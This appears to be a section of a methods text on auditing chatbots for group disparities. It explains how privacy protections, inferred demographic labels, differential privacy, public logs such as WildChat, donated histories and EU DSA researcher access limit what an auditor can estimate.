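An auditor who wants to compare how a chatbot treats two groups needs to know each user's group and enough about the requests to compare similar ones. But a medical question stored with its time and the user's town and ethnicity could identify somebody, and the long personal histories that made adjustment work so well in the Facebook link-sharing study would reveal even more. Companies therefore delete, blur or withhold parts of their logs, and each of these protections limits what an auditor can estimate.

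Usage logs often lack data on group membership, such as race or religion, because a chatbot can answer questions without it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Age and sex are not on that list. Guessing someone's ethnicity from their name probably falls under the same prohibition.

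As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act has an exception in Article 10(5) that lets the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be inadequate. The provider can't give anyone else access to the sensitive data, including an outside auditor, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The exception wouldn't usually cover a general chatbot, which isn't high-risk merely because many people use it. Lawmakers have since amended the Act, so the current conditions may differ.

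### Inferred attributes

A company can guess user attributes that it doesn't record. In a report on India, OpenAI inferred users' demographics from their names, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, the system refuses 10% of A's prompts and 15% of B's, and a classifier assigns 20% of each group to the other one. Of the prompts labeled B, 80% really come from B. Of those labeled A, 20% do. The gap between the labeled groups is

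(0.8 − 0.2) × 5 = 3 points

An auditor who knows the error rates can divide the measured gap by 0.6 to recover the true 5 points, but this makes the interval two-thirds wider. The measured gap shrinks more if one group is small. If only 10% of prompts come from B and the error rates stay the same, most prompts labeled B actually come from A, and the 5-point gap shrinks to 1.4 points.

The correction works only if the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to refusals within each group. Take 1,000 prompts from each group, so that the classifier labels 200 of B's prompts as A's and 200 of A's as B's. The result depends on how many of B's 200 mislabeled prompts the system refused:

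| Refusals among B's 200 mislabeled prompts | Refusal rate, labeled A | Refusal rate, labeled B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 17% | +9 points |
| 30 (B's usual rate) | 11% | 14% | +3 points |
| 60 | 14% | 11% | −3 points |

The true gap is 5 points in every row. The first row could occur if B's users with the strongest dialect are both the easiest to label and the most likely to get refusals. The last row could occur if B's users write more formally when they ask about medicines, so that the classifier misses their dialect, and those questions are refused more often. To find out which row applies, the auditor could ask a sample of users which group they belong to, then compare the classifier's error rates for refused and answered prompts.

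Inferred labels are less of a problem when the auditor wants to know how the system responds to the information the labels are inferred from, such as a user's name. If a chatbot receives the name, a label derived from it describes roughly what the chatbot could have inferred, even if the label is wrong about the person.

*How People Use ChatGPT* offers a partial check on OpenAI's guesses of gender from names, because its participants reported their own gender. Its results broadly match the patterns in OpenAI's India report, with men asking for more technical help and women for more practical guidance. This suggests that the name-based labels get the direction of these gender gaps right, but it doesn't show how much labeling errors shrank them.

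### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. Let D and D′ be two logs that differ only in one person's records, and let M be a calculation that involves some randomness. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

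A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, including someone's records can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely.

The usual method is to add random noise to each count before releasing it. If each person contributes one conversation, nobody can change a count by more than 1, and noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε is enough, which is 1.4 when ε is 1. Noise of 1.4 refusals moves the refusal rate by 2.8 percentage points in a group of 50 conversations, but by only 0.03 points in a group of 5,000.

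The 2.8 points of noise add fairly little uncertainty, because small samples are already imprecise. With a true refusal rate of 10%, chance alone typically moves the rate in a sample of 50 by about 4.2 points, and the noise raises this to about 5.1. The auditor can widen the interval to allow for the noise, because it averages zero and the company can publish its size, but there is no equally simple correction for mislabeled groups.

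Adjusting for confounders increases the error from the noise added for privacy. Suppose a group has 1,000 conversations. The noise in a single count of its refusals moves the overall refusal rate by 0.14 percentage points. If the auditor instead needs separate counts for 100 kinds of request, with 10 conversations of each kind, every count gets its own noise, and together they move the overall rate by 1.4 points. Finer matching increases the error further.

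Each additional result about the same people also weakens their privacy protection, because the values of ε add up. An auditor who wants ten overlapping counts with a total ε of 1 can use an ε of only 0.1 for each. The noise on each count then has a standard deviation of 14, or 28 percentage points for a group of 50.

Heavy users cause a similar problem. If one person can have 20 conversations in the log, hiding that person takes 20 times as much noise as hiding one conversation. The company could count only one conversation per user, but that would change the estimand, because each user would have equal weight however often they use the chatbot.

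### Aggregated summaries

Companies can also publish summaries and keep the conversations private. Anthropic's Clio, described by its researchers in 2024, uses a language model to summarize conversations with Claude and sort them into topics, so analysts see the topics but not what anyone wrote. *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that outsiders can't re-analyze such reports, because the companies choose the categories and don't release the conversations.

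Summaries are enough for some comparisons between groups. The invented comparison of English and Polish prompts before and after an update needed only monthly refusal rates for each language. Adjusting for differences between groups takes more. In the refusal table with the 3.0-point adjusted gap, suppose that the company had published only these figures:

| Published figure | | |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate by group | Group A: 5.6% | Group B: 15.8% |
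| Refusal rate by risk | Low: 2% | High: 24% |
| High-risk prompts per 1,000 | Group A: 200 | Group B: 600 |

The auditor can't recover the 3.0 points from these figures. The auditor can work out that the system refused 24 low-risk prompts, but not which group sent them. If all 24 came from A, the adjusted gap is 5.0 points. If all 24 came from B, it is −1.0 points, and the system seems to favor B slightly.

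A table of refusals by group and risk together would settle this. But the auditor would then need another table to adjust for the time of day, and no published table would allow matching on the text of individual prompts. Companies also avoid reporting on very small groups. Hicke and Tomlinson, in their study of Bing Copilot, reported only figures that each covered more than 200 users. They worked with individual conversations in a secure environment, after details such as email addresses had been automatically removed, but could not release the conversations. They repeated the analysis on WildChat partly because they could publish their code and classifications for that dataset.

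### What the public logs lack

Because LMSYS-Chat-1M has no timestamps or user identifiers, an auditor can match similar prompts but can't compare the weeks before and after an update. The auditor also can't tell whether a hundred similar conversations came from a hundred people or from one, which substantially affects the width of a confidence interval.

WildChat's hashed addresses are a poor way to link conversations by the same user. After removing addresses that looked like shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson had about 2.52 million conversations from 1.83 million addresses, or 1.4 conversations per address. People who switch between home and work appear as two users, and some people who share a network may still appear as one. Copilot's logs combine account logins with cookies, which is much more reliable.

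Ai2 also moved WildChat conversations flagged as toxic into a separate release with restricted access. An auditor who uses only the open release therefore misses many of the requests a chatbot is most likely to refuse, which is a form of selection into the log.

Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison shows how far WildChat is from ordinary use. They sampled 11,905 Copilot users, from people who used it on a single day to people who used it on 50 or more, and sorted the conversations in both logs by subject. These are the shares for the least active users, who appeared on 10 days or fewer:

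| Subject | Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

WildChat's mix of subjects and tasks is closest to that of Copilot's heaviest users, but even WildChat's occasional users wrote fiction and code at much higher rates than those users did. An auditor could weight WildChat's conversations to match Copilot's mix of subjects, but would have to assume that the few WildChat users who asked about travel resemble the many Copilot users who did.

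WildChat also has huge spikes in daily conversations from about September 2024, mostly from prompts sent in bulk. Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything from that month onward, the last 11 months of the log. An analyst who included those months in an interrupted time series could easily mistake a burst of translation jobs for the effect of a new model version.

Reliable user identifiers also help separate changes in individual users' behavior from changes in who is using the system. Over six months, the average Copilot conversation grew to about 1.5 times as many messages, and their language became more complex. Individual users changed far less, with complexity rising by 6% to 10%. Most of the overall change came from new users with different habits. This supports the suspicion that a changing mix of users explains some of the drops in diversity that Qiu and colleagues found in WildChat.

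Linking conversations builds a profile of their author. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reproduces several versions of a time-travel story that one WildChat user kept revising, taken from more than 30 similar conversations. The plot, about a news editor from Los Angeles, is harmless, but the same kind of linking would connect a person's questions about a divorce, a medical diagnosis and a debt.

### Donated histories

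Researchers can avoid some of these gaps by asking users for their data. ChatGPT lets people export their complete history, and researchers in Europe have similarly used people's right under the GDPR to get a copy of their data. The company doesn't have to approve studies done this way.

*How People Use ChatGPT* uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people recruited through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. A program on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. The exports cover more than three years, and the data combine information about the model with self-reported attributes, which neither public log does.

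The participants are also an unusual group. All of them do paid work online and agreed to share their histories for money, and two-thirds are men. Privacy probably affects who takes part, since people with sensitive conversations have more reason to refuse.

The study has many conversations but far fewer people. In a sample with 29,451 conversations, coursework made up 33% of women's conversations in Pakistan and 21% of men's. The interval for this 12-point gap still includes zero, because only 50 of the Pakistani participants were women and the number of conversations varied greatly from person to person. The researchers accounted for this by resampling whole users rather than single conversations. Of the gender gaps in work, coursework and personal use, only India's coursework gap (26% for women, 18% for men) remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

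They treat even this gap as descriptive rather than causal, because the study was observational and the groups were unequal. That is sensible, since the women in the Indian sample may have been students more often than the men. The gaps also concern what people ask, so an auditor can't use them to answer either of an audit's two questions. An auditor could instead match similar requests from men and women in the same exports and compare the chatbot's replies. However, the exports might not show everything that reached the model, such as hidden instructions.

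Complete histories allow comparisons within users. The share of conversations in which people mainly express feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 points between users' first three active months and their last three, typically 20 months apart. People who had started at different times changed in parallel, so newcomers don't explain the rise. Hicke and Tomlinson instead found stable habits on Copilot, perhaps because their study lasted only six months and measured other things. Both studies required linking conversations that belonged to the same person.

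### Legal access in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal route to company data. It applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning that they reach at least 45 million users a month in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the two kinds of access under Article 40:

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
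|---|---|---|
| Data | Publicly accessible on the service | Not public |
| Researchers | Independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profits | The same, but also affiliated with a research institution and vetted |
| Who handles the request | The company | A national regulator |
| Purpose | Research on systemic risks in the EU | The same, or research on the company's measures against them |

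The systemic risks include discrimination and serious harm to mental well-being, so a study of unequal refusals could qualify. A study of how a companion chatbot affects its users could also qualify if the service were designated.

Chatbots were outside this system until recently. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to be designated, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

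The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and it is unclear how far it covers ordinary chats. The Next Web reports that it doesn't cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less sure, because companies must assess risks from their service and its "related systems", and they think there is a case that the chat function is one. If it isn't, a researcher might be able to get records of searches and cited sources but not of the conversations in which someone asked about self-harm or paracetamol.

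Article 40(12) is unlikely to help much with this, because most chatbot conversations are private. Article 40(4) could help, but it has been slow. Applications opened in late October 2025, and regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that none had been approved, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, but AlgorithmWatch itself announced only that it was requesting the data.

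DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a team's account of its rejected application for TikTok data. The team applied on 28 October 2025, and the Irish regulator replied in February, after about 80 working days, the normal limit. The regulator said the application had failed on five of seven points, including proof of the researchers' status, their independence from commercial interests and their data security, even though two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

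A successful applicant may never receive a copy of the data, because the regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment run by the company or a third party. The company can't limit which analytical tools researchers use there unless the regulator's conditions allow it. Working this way protects users without adding noise to the data or merging groups, so researchers could still match individual prompts.

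### What each kind of access permits

| Access | What an auditor can see | Designs it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Full inputs, risk scores, past experiments and the models themselves | All of them, if the company kept the records |
| Vetted researcher | Whatever the regulator's request covers | Potentially most of them, though not yet for any chatbot |
| Donated histories | Conversations, times, model information and self-reported attributes | Matching on text, comparisons within users and before an update |
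| WildChat | Conversations, times, model versions and weak links between users | Matching on text, identical prompts with different answers, version changes and congestion |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations and model names | Matching on text and identical prompts with different answers |
| Company summaries | Rates for groups the company has chosen | Difference-in-differences, if the rates cover several periods |

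Even people inside a company may have no record of users' race, and the company decides what they publish. The DSA also requires designated services to pay for a yearly independent audit, but the first audits differed considerably from the studies described here. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth in the assessment of AI systems. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, which can confirm that a safeguard exists without showing how the system treats people. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and observing how the system responds.

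Vetted researchers need to know what data to ask for. Designated companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described the existing ones as superficial. Once a request succeeds, the company should also supply documentation such as changelogs, which would give the dates of updates for an interrupted time series. To study a safety threshold, a researcher would need to request the first score for each conversation, the cutoff and the version of the model that answered. Researchers have also asked for records of companies' own A/B tests, which could serve as instruments.

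Article 40 covers data, so researchers may still be unable to replay logged requests on the product itself. To rerun the requests with a different name in them, they would probably still need the API, which can behave quite differently from the product that produced the log.
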